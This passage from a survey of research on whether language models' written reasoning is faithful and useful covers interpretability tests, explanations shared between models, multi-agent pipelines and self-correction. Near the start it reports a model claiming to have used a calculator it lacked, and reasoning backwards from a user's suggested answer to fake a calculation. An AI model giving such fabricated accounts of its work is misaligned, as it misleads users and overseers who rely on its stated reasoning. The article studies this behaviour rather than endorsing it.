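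Lindsey and colleagues studied reasoning written before the answer by comparing problems that the model could and couldn't solve. To find the square root of 0.64, the model actually took the square root of 64. It got 8 even when the user suggested a different answer.

The model could not compute the cosine of 23,423. In response to one prompt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user asked for the cosine multiplied by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5 to get 0.8. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's number, the model changed its chain of thought to reach the new one.

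This explanation is unfaithful because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. The answer may still depend on the explanation, as with the professor's hint. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6 in the text, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a broader test of how suggestions affect a model's output, using two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Patching the activations over the question and over line breaks, spaces or punctuation in the response accounted for 16.2% and 19.3% of the suggestion's effect on the output. Patching random tokens accounted for less, but most of the effect must have reached the output some other way, possibly through the words of the explanation.

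Lindsey and colleagues also found information stored at a line break. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the line ending in that word. Suppressing those features made it write a different line, which ended in "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break, so it can't have acted directly on the final word. This avoids the ambiguity in the steering experiments by Cox and colleagues, who kept steering the model until the answer was complete.

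These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's number.

### What internal tests add to edited text

A model can process an edited explanation much as it would any other prompt, but a patched or steered activation may be unlike anything it encountered in training. Cox and colleagues found that strong steering increasingly produced output with no readable answer. Dutta and colleagues found that setting the output of some components to zero damaged the whole computation, so they used average values instead. A fall in accuracy after such an intervention may therefore reflect general damage, and the random controls only partly rule this out.

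Internal tests are better at finding where an explanation came from. Editing the explanation can show that the answer follows the 0.8, but not that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Editing is still the more direct way to test whether the answer depends on the explanation, and its results are easier to interpret than a probe score or an overlap of features.

Both approaches indicate that models rely less on written reasoning when the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. On easy MMLU questions, a probe could decode the final answer long before a monitor following the written reasoning could predict it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Stopping the reasoning once the probe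 was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

They also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, at least in these models. However, Scalena and colleagues found that rechecking late in a chain often had no effect on the answer.

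Most of the other experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and short, tidy tasks, and it is unclear how far their results apply to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models reach their answers largely within the chain. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering reversed that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model's reasoning then often justified the new choice. Deciding whether to use a tool may be easier to do in advance than working out an answer that takes several steps.

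## Can one model's explanation guide another?

In most of the experiments so far, the model that wrote an explanation also answered from it. That model could have reached the same answer again from the question, or responded to its own wording in a way that no other model would. Giving the explanation to a different model removes the second possibility. The second model has no access to the first model's internal states, so any help it gets must come from the text. For example, the filler dots that helped DeepSeek V3 would not give a second model any of the values that DeepSeek V3 computed over them.

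An explanation passed from one model to another is a supplied explanation, unlike the externally written ones that Dhaini and colleagues put in demonstrations. The receiving model usually gets the question too, so it may not need the explanation, and if the explanation states the answer, the model can copy it. A failure can also have more than one cause. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a coherent explanation can still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in.

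### One explanation, five models

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether a shared explanation leads different reasoning models to the same answer. They used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value such as a risk score. One model wrote a chain of thought for each problem. OpenAI's o4-mini then deleted every sentence that stated the answer and left the rest unchanged. The researchers put the remaining text where each of five models would normally write its own reasoning, so nothing in the input marked it as another model's work.

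Agreement between pairs of models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%, but much of that agreement was on wrong answers. No shared explanation raised the five models' average accuracy above about 41%, and two models can't both be right more often than either one is. So at least 25 of the 66 percentage points must come from pairs that gave the same wrong answer.

The table gives each model's accuracy with no explanation and with explanations from four of the writers. Where a model appears as both writer and receiver, it received its own explanation.

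| Receiver | No explanation | From Nemotron (1.5B) | From OpenThinker (7B) | From gpt-oss-20b | From QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 10% | 14% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenThinker (7B) | 18% | 15% | 24% | 44% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 24% | 26% | 43% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 30% | 26% | 40% | 38% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 34% | 25% | 44% | 37% |

Strong models' explanations helped the two weak models a lot, and weak models' explanations hurt the strong ones. The clearest case is gpt-oss-20b, which solved 45% of the problems with no explanation and did no better with its own. With Nemotron's explanations it solved only 24%, even though it could still have worked from the patient's notes. Its answers therefore depended on the explanations it was given.

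Removing the stated answers from the three larger writers' explanations lowered average accuracy by only two to four points. Nemotron was the exception, scoring 39% with gpt-oss-20b's full explanations and 26% with the edited ones. The small average drop could mean that the receivers were following the reasoning. But removing the last line of a clinical calculation may leave only one addition to do, so the edited text could still contain nearly all of the answer.

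Agreement can also rise without accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning and passed their explanations to the same five receivers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, training raised the receivers' agreement from 11% to 39% but left their accuracy at about 30%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training raised both, and accuracy went from 25% to 44%. Training apparently made the DeepSeek model's explanations easier to follow without making them more correct.

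On a second task, in which a model must describe the rule behind five input-output pairs, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%. The score measures similarity of wording, so different descriptions can still partly agree, which leaves less room for a shared explanation to raise the score.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate some of the explanations. The raters found DAPO-Qwen-32B's explanations much clearer than gpt-oss-20b's, yet receiving models were about equally accurate with either. Across the four kinds of explanation in the study, those that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings. Four kinds are too few to establish a trend, and the raters didn't have to use the explanations to solve problems.

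### Revealing the explanation a tenth at a time

A complete explanation that works could be working as a lesson or as an answer key. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate the two by revealing explanations gradually. Three open reasoning models acted as writers and four weaker ones as receivers, which makes twelve pairs. The researchers cut each explanation into ten parts of similar length and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. They used two conditions:

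- In the *forced* condition, they closed the reasoning at the cut and made the receiver answer at once.
- In the *free* condition, they left the reasoning open, and the receiver could continue it before answering.

In each condition the receiver made five attempts at every length, and its most common answer counted.

With the complete explanation, receivers did almost exactly as well as the writers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME and 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On their own, the receivers solved 15.6% to 45.6% of the AIME problems, while the writers solved 70.0% to 84.4%.

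The receivers closed that gap differently in the two conditions. Cheng and colleagues recorded when each receiver first gave the right answer, counting only problems that the writer had solved. On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers in the forced condition came after the explanation had stated the answer. In the free condition, 88.11% came before the explanation had stated it.

The forced result fits the limits on what a model can compute in one pass, since contest problems often need many dependent steps. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted the answer as stated once the right number appeared anywhere in the text. If the answer is 25, an unrelated 25 in an early calculation would count.

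### How many of those problems could the receiver solve alone?

The 88.11% figure is harder to interpret because it presumably includes problems the receiver could solve with no explanation. On those problems, the receiver's first correct answer comes before the writer has stated anything, so it would count as an early success. The receivers solved about a third of the problems alone, so these could make up many of the early successes.

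We can roughly estimate the number of early successes from the published accuracies. AIME had 90 problems in the three years tested, and the three writers solved 76, 63 and 69 of them. Each writer was paired with four receivers, so the writer was right in 832 runs. Complete explanations nearly always worked, so if we assume the receiver was eventually right in all of these runs, about 0.881 × 832, or 733, would be early successes.

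The receivers solved 124 problems alone between them, which comes to 372 runs across the three writers. Suppose that all 372 were among the early successes. Then

(733 − 372) / (832 − 372) = 361 / 460 ≈ 78%.

So up to half of the early successes may have needed no explanation. But on problems the receiver couldn't solve alone, it still usually succeeded before the text stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues' own count of such cases is higher, at 494. That count may include problems the writer got wrong, and receivers' results can vary between runs.

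Because of that variation, 78% is probably too high as an estimate of how often a partial explanation made the difference. A receiver had ten chances, with successively longer explanations, and needed only one correct result. Suppose its most common answer to some problem is right one time in five, whatever text it receives. The chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so some of the apparent help must be luck. But average accuracy also rose as the explanations got longer, which luck wouldn't produce.

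Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the text available in the 494 cases. In 235, the text mainly gave an approach. For example, in a problem about a game where players remove 1 or 4 tokens at a time, the explanation had reached the rule that a position is losing if both available moves lead to winning positions. In another 234, the text contained part of the derivation. For a problem about three numbers that add up to 300, the writer had reduced a long expression to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. The labels are approximate, since the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

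Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers in the forced condition came before the explanation stated the answer, largely because receivers already knew many of the answers or could guess among the options. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about who lives in which house and what they own, so an answer has many parts. Receivers who had to answer at once first got the whole answer right when the explanation had given an average of 82.8% of those parts, compared with 37.7% for receivers who could continue reasoning.

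### A less favorable result on harder problems

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar test. They chose mathematics problems that a receiver model solved at most once in eight attempts, which excluded most problems it could solve alone. They then started the receiver's reasoning with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1's, and let it continue.

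On problems that were hard for all ten receivers, none solved more than 9.2%. When each receiver had its own set of hard problems, the rates were between 19.7% and 35.0%. Even these rates are inflated, because 18.6% of the partial explanations already contained the right answer. Receivers sometimes rejected a correct answer in the text and then gave a wrong one. In coding, rates on the shared problems reached 47.3%, but most of the partial explanations revealed the answer.

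The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues counted a receiver as successful if it was right with at least one length of explanation, while Li and Goyal averaged over lengths and attempts, which gives a much lower number for the same behavior. Li and Goyal's shared problems were also harder, since models with up to 32 billion parameters had failed on them. A partial explanation seems to help most with problems slightly beyond the receiver, because the receiver still has to complete the remaining steps itself.

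Li and Goyal also ran the opposite test, inserting part of a model's reasoning about a different question into a chain that would otherwise have led to the right answer. AM-Thinking-32B, the model with the best mathematics scores, recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. So a model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at judging text inserted into its reasoning. This may partly explain why weak explanations harmed gpt-oss-20b so much.

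### Which pairs work well together

*CoT-X* (2025) covers more combinations than these studies. It tested eight models, four from the DeepSeek-R1 family and four from Qwen3, each as both writer and receiver, which gives 64 pairs including each model with itself. The questions were 7,501 multiple-choice items from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions. Another copy of Qwen3-32B shortened each explanation to between 64 and 1,024 tokens before passing it on.

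Pairs of models from the same family were the most reliable. Between families, DeepSeek explanations worked better for Qwen models than Qwen explanations did for DeepSeek models. Larger models wrote more useful explanations and made better use of the ones they received. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations and a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters received them, the pair kept much of the accuracy of using the larger model for both jobs, with less compute.

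The difference between the two directions may have little to do with the explanations. Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-7B when each answered alone, so a pair with a Qwen receiver would tend to do better whatever text it got. Measuring how well explanations transfer would require subtracting the score each receiver gets alone. Li and Goyal's tests also didn't show an advantage to staying within a family. Some of their receivers had learned to reason by training on the output of one of the stronger models, and these receivers did no better with explanations from that model than with explanations from others.

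The researchers also compared their summaries with explanations cut off at the same length. At 64 tokens, average accuracy was 52% with summaries and 37% with the cut text. Most of this gain could come from passing on the answer. The shortest summaries keep the conclusion and the main evidence for it, whereas the first 64 tokens of an explanation thousands of tokens long will seldom do more than restate the question. The comparison is useful for someone who wants answers that take little compute, but it doesn't show whether summarizing the reasoning helps beyond passing on the result.

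### When the last agent never receives the original

In all of these experiments the receiver also had the question, but some systems pass on only the explanation. Fernandez built one such system in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026). It has three agents, each a call to a language model with its own role. A *Collector* reads a politician's claim and writes a neutral report. An *Evaluator* reads only the report and writes a critical assessment. A *Decider* reads only the assessment and chooses one of six labels, from "pants-fire" (an outrageous lie) to "true".

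Fernandez gave the system 50 claims, ten for each label except "true". With GPT-4.1-mini in all three roles, the Decider labeled 48% of the claims "half-true" and 42% "barely-true". It never chose "mostly-true", the correct label for a fifth of the claims. The pattern was similar on 500 claims, where "half-true" made up 62.8% of the labels it assigned. A single agent that received the claim directly spread its labels more widely.

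To find where the distinctions disappeared, Fernandez converted the texts at each stage into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. He averaged the embeddings for each correct label and measured the mean distance between these averages. This distance was 0.1480 for the original claims, 0.1484 for the Collector's reports and 0.1328 for the Evaluator's assessments, a fall of 10.3% from the original. An earlier version of the study gave a fall of 41.7% because it used Italian prompts with English claims. With the same Evaluator prompt, the fall was 28.2% for movie reviews and 9.1% for synthetic emergency-room cases.

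The distance depended on the Evaluator's instructions. It stayed the same when the Evaluator passed the report on unaltered, fell by 28.3% when the Evaluator was asked for a balanced assessment, and rose by 45% when it was asked for reasons to believe the claim. In that last case, however, the Decider usually chose "mostly-true" or "true". So slanted intermediate text can push the final labels in one direction even when the distance grows.

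The distance is a doubtful measure of how well the texts distinguish the labels. For political claims that had gone through little or no rewriting, it was about 0.43 with ten claims per label and 0.14 with a hundred. If the labels had no effect on the embeddings, averaging ten times as many texts would shrink the distance by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which is close to the observed factor of about 3. Most of the distance is therefore probably sampling noise, and the fall at the Evaluator may only mean that its assessments resemble one another. The shift in the final labels is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on this measure.

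### What the receiver loses

A result from information theory explains why replacing the original is risky. Write y for the correct answer, C for everything the first agent has in its input, and M for the message it passes on. If M depends only on C, then

I(y; C) ≥ I(y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the *data processing inequality*. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to argue that one agent with the full context can in principle do at least as well as a second agent that has only the message. The proof is simple: an agent that has C could write the message itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it.

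The inequality concerns a reader with unlimited ability. The juggler's question already determines that there are 4 blue golf balls, so no explanation can add information about the answer. An explanation can still make the answer much easier to compute, which is why a weak model may do better with a strong model's message than with the question. The inequality also doesn't rule out passing on both the question and the explanation, which is the best arrangement in many cases.

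A receiver that doesn't see the original question can't check what it is given, just like the inference call in selection-inference. If the writer misreads the question and passes on only "There are 10 golf balls, and half of them are blue," the receiver will answer 5, and later steps have almost no chance of correcting the error. The writer also has to predict what the receiver will need. If the next question is how many balls are not golf balls, the message is useless because it leaves out the total of 16.

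### One agent or several, with the same budget

Systems with several agents often score higher than a single model, but they also tend to write far more text. Tran and Kiela gave both setups the same limit on thinking tokens, which are spent on reasoning before an answer. They tested four models on two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In the *sequential* system, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate agent carries out each step, and a final agent turns their outputs into an answer. In the *debate* system, two agents answer and then criticize each other's answers before a judge picks one.

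The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both benchmarks.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the best average, though debate's was almost as high at the higher limits. Much of the multi-agent systems' advantage at 100 tokens comes from Gemini models, which don't keep strictly to the limit. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 320 thinking tokens in the sequential system and 84 as a single agent, though both had a limit of 100.

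The token limits were also only upper bounds. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B used about 1,500 as a single agent, 1,800 in the sequential system and 4,500 in debates. The single agent did better with fewer tokens, which strengthens the case that earlier gains from multiple agents came partly from extra computation.

The data processing inequality doesn't fully explain the sequential system's lower scores, because each of its agents received the original question, the full plan and the outputs of earlier steps. The agents didn't receive the private reasoning behind those outputs. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but not in the sequential system. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but not in the final answer. A single agent can also lose an answer this way, as it did in 9 of the 72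 questions that only the sequential system got right. More often, the right answer never came up in the sequential agents' reasoning. These agents considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent and tended to drift away from the question.

Splitting up the work sometimes helped when the reasoning text was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the reasoning tokens with random ones before the model answered, the sequential system did better than the single agent. It also did better when they masked 70% of the words, but not when they deleted that many or added irrelevant sentences. The sequential system did better possibly because it restates the question and the plan at every step, so its agents can still use those when the reasoning is unreadable.

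## Can a model correct its reasoning without outside feedback?

In *self-correction*, a model criticizes its own answer and then revises it, whereas the agents in the debates described above criticize each other's answers. The criticism is an intermediate explanation about both the problem and the model's earlier attempt. Self-correction is *intrinsic* if the model gets no external feedback and must judge for itself whether its first answer was right.

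Two widely cited papers from March 2023 reported that loops of this kind worked well. By the end of that year, other researchers had traced much of the improvement on reasoning tasks to information from outside the model. Results from 2026 are more favorable, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Passing a criticism forward

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, proposed a loop with three kinds of call to the same model. The first call writes a draft y₀ for the input x. A feedback call receives x and the current draft yₜ, and writes a criticism fₜ. A refine call then samples the next draft from

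p(y | x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ),

so its input contains every earlier draft and criticism. The loop stops when the model finds nothing more to change, or after four rounds. In one example, the draft is a Python function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The criticism is that this is slow and that N(N + 1)/2 gives the same result, and the next draft uses the formula.

To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or left it out. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. In code optimization, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

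The loop barely helped with mathematics. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT's rose from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4's rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. About 25% of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model uses criticism to start again instead of editing a draft. After a failed attempt, it writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and a program puts up to three such lessons in the prompt for the next attempt. In one text-based household game, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that had a lamp on it, but went looking for a lamp elsewhere and failed. Its lesson was to go to that desk and find the lamp first, and the second attempt succeeded.

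For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and a computer ran them on its program. GPT-4 solved 30 of 50 hard Rust problems (60%) at the first attempt, and 34 (68%) with both the tests and the written lessons. It solved 26 (52%) with lessons but no tests, and 30 (60%) with tests but no lessons. With so few problems, these differences are only weak evidence that the method needs both parts. Shinn and colleagues think that without tests the model couldn't tell when its program was already right, and kept making harmful edits.

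Tests that the model writes itself can also mislead it. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the method lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. On another set, about 1% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

### Where outside feedback can enter

External feedback can enter a critique-and-revise loop at several steps.

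| Step | What the model does alone | What an outside source can add |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to revise | Judges its own answer | A verdict of right or wrong |
| Writing the criticism | Rereads the question and its answer | An error message, a failed test or the location of the mistake |
| Choosing what to submit | Submits the last attempt or picks one itself | A checker's choice among the attempts |

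Reflexion adds outside information to the criticism by running tests. In its HotpotQA experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and let the model retry only the questions it got wrong. Madaan and colleagues tried a similar rule for mathematics, allowing a revision only if the current answer was incorrect. With this rule, the gains on GSM8K rose to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4.

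A loop that stops at the first right answer can never spoil one, so its accuracy can only go up.

### Revision without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much the results depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They let models revise up to twice, first with this rule and then with no outside help.

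| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Revised only when wrong | Revised twice, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain turned into a loss when the correct answers were unavailable. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the direction is the same throughout.

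The 89.7% on CommonsenseQA can be explained without self-correction. Suppose a program replaces each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four options, then guesses among the remaining three if that is also wrong. It would correct half of the wrong answers on average, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% (75.8 + 24.2/2) without understanding any of the questions.

The wrong options in CommonsenseQA are often loosely related to the question, and Huang and colleagues think a request to find problems pushes the model toward one of them, which could explain the large loss on that benchmark. The prompt's wording made some difference. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round when asked to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

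Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from comparisons with weak baselines. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence containing a long list of given words, and revision raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. The prompt for revising explained the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

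The other weak baseline used less computation than the debate method it was compared with. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses to each question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine independent responses, a method called *self-consistency*, scored 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found unfair tests of self-correction across the literature. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Some studies of removing harmful language, for example, never told the model to avoid it in the first draft. They concluded that no major study up to mid-2024 had shown prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks under fair conditions.

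Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. They also found wide agreement that models can revise well when given reliable feedback, so they concluded that the difficulty is in producing that feedback.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

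In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. For most of the puzzles, human readers marked the first wrong step, and they nearly always agreed on where it was. Models then had to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy.

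To test the second ability, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then continued from there. On the puzzles about swapped objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. A right answer could change because some solutions contained a mistake but still ended correctly.

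Part of this gain came from trying again. When PaLM 2 restarted from a random step instead, it fixed 20.4% of the wrong answers on the same puzzles and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Across all five tasks, restarting from the true location of the mistake fixed between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, while restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location therefore helped a lot, but it is generous help because it also reveals that there is a mistake.

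Whether a model corrects an error depends on the error's source as well as its location. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models fix the same kind of error in their own output and in text presented as someone else's. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 78% of the errors attributed to someone else and 48% of its own. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognized flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it and 17.3% of the time when the reasoning was its own. Reviewing reasoning separately is a different task from recovering from an error in the middle of a chain, which reasoning models usually managed in the experiments with planted errors.

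### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

Revision changes a model's accuracy in only two ways. It can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. For N questions,

net gain = (wrong answers fixed − right answers spoiled) / N.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report both numbers for five models. One of their tasks is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of 234 problems at first. Unaided revision fixed 42 of its 57 wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, so

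net gain = (42 − 0) / 234 ≈ 17.9 percentage points,

which took its accuracy from 75.64% to 93.59%.

The table's other columns cover 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all the questions. The Gemini Pro row shows results for Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam.

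| Model | SAT accuracy | Fixed | Spoiled | Exam accuracy | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62% → 64.96% | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64% → 93.59% | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63% → 92.74% | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68% → 82.91% | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5 | 8.5 |
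| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.16% → 35.40% | 10.56 | 9.32 |

All five gains on SAT were statistically significant, but on the exam only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's were. Haiku made a small gain on the exam by correcting 22 of its 178 wrong answers while changing 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. That looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes.

### Why an easily checked answer helps

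A small SAT problem shows the difference. Suppose the formula requires all of these:

- A or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

Someone who proposes that A, B and C are all true can check the three conditions one by one. The first two hold but the third fails, so the answer is wrong and B or C must change. Making B false satisfies all three conditions. Finding an answer from scratch can be far harder than checking one, because n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations, while checking a combination takes only one pass through the conditions.

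The model can therefore use the problem itself, rather than an outside checker, to tell whether its answer is right and get a good idea of where any mistake is. A model that does this check properly has little reason to change a right answer. However, checking an answer to an expert question in chemistry or history usually takes the same knowledge as answering it.

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Two other language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Revision lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which had one of the lowest ratings. But ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains, because the largest (16.2 points) was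 on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and those had only a middling rating. Tasks that required more reasoning also tended to gain more.

The SAT result is the best evidence here that a model can improve its answers unaided, but Huang and colleagues' two objections still apply to it. The model was first prompted for an assignment that satisfied every condition, then prompted to revise its answer as a skeptical verifier, checking the conditions one at a time. Stav and colleagues argue correctly that the revision prompt added no information about the problem, but the same advice in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without a revision.

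They also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as sampling several answers. As a rough estimate, if Haiku made two independent attempts at each SAT problem and a checker always picked a correct answer when there was one, its accuracy would be 1 − (1 − 0.7564)², or 94.1%. That is slightly higher than the 93.59% it reached by revising. For Mistral the same calculation gives 57.3%, well below the 64.96% it reached by revising. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model tends to fail on the same problems twice, so its attempts aren't independent. Mistral's second call therefore seems to have improved accuracy more than a second try would have, though the fuller instructions could be the reason.

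### When a revision is worth making

The net gain also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it in terms of two rates. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

net gain = (1 − a) · r − a · h.

If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, revision raises accuracy only when r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy, r must exceed h, but at 90% it must be more than nine times as large. Tyen and colleagues report r = 43.9% and h = 6.7% for swapped objects. At those rates, a model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

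Zhang tested 29 open models on math word problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause). Some combinations of model and dataset were missing, which left 82. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Llama-3.1-8B made one of the largest gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers but made 44 right answers wrong, 19.1% of those that had been right. The low starting point accounts for much of the gain. Jia and Mu measured 55.3% for the same model on the same benchmark, which suggests that Zhang's first prompt got unusually poor answers from it. If revision still corrected 35.0% of wrong answers (r) and made 19.1% of right answers wrong (h), a model that started at 55.3% would gain about 5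 points instead of 25.5.

Revising improves some answers and worsens others, so Zhang trained a small classifier, the *gate*, to decide when to ask for a revision. The gate decides before the revision is written, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. The table compares the gate with two simpler policies.

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
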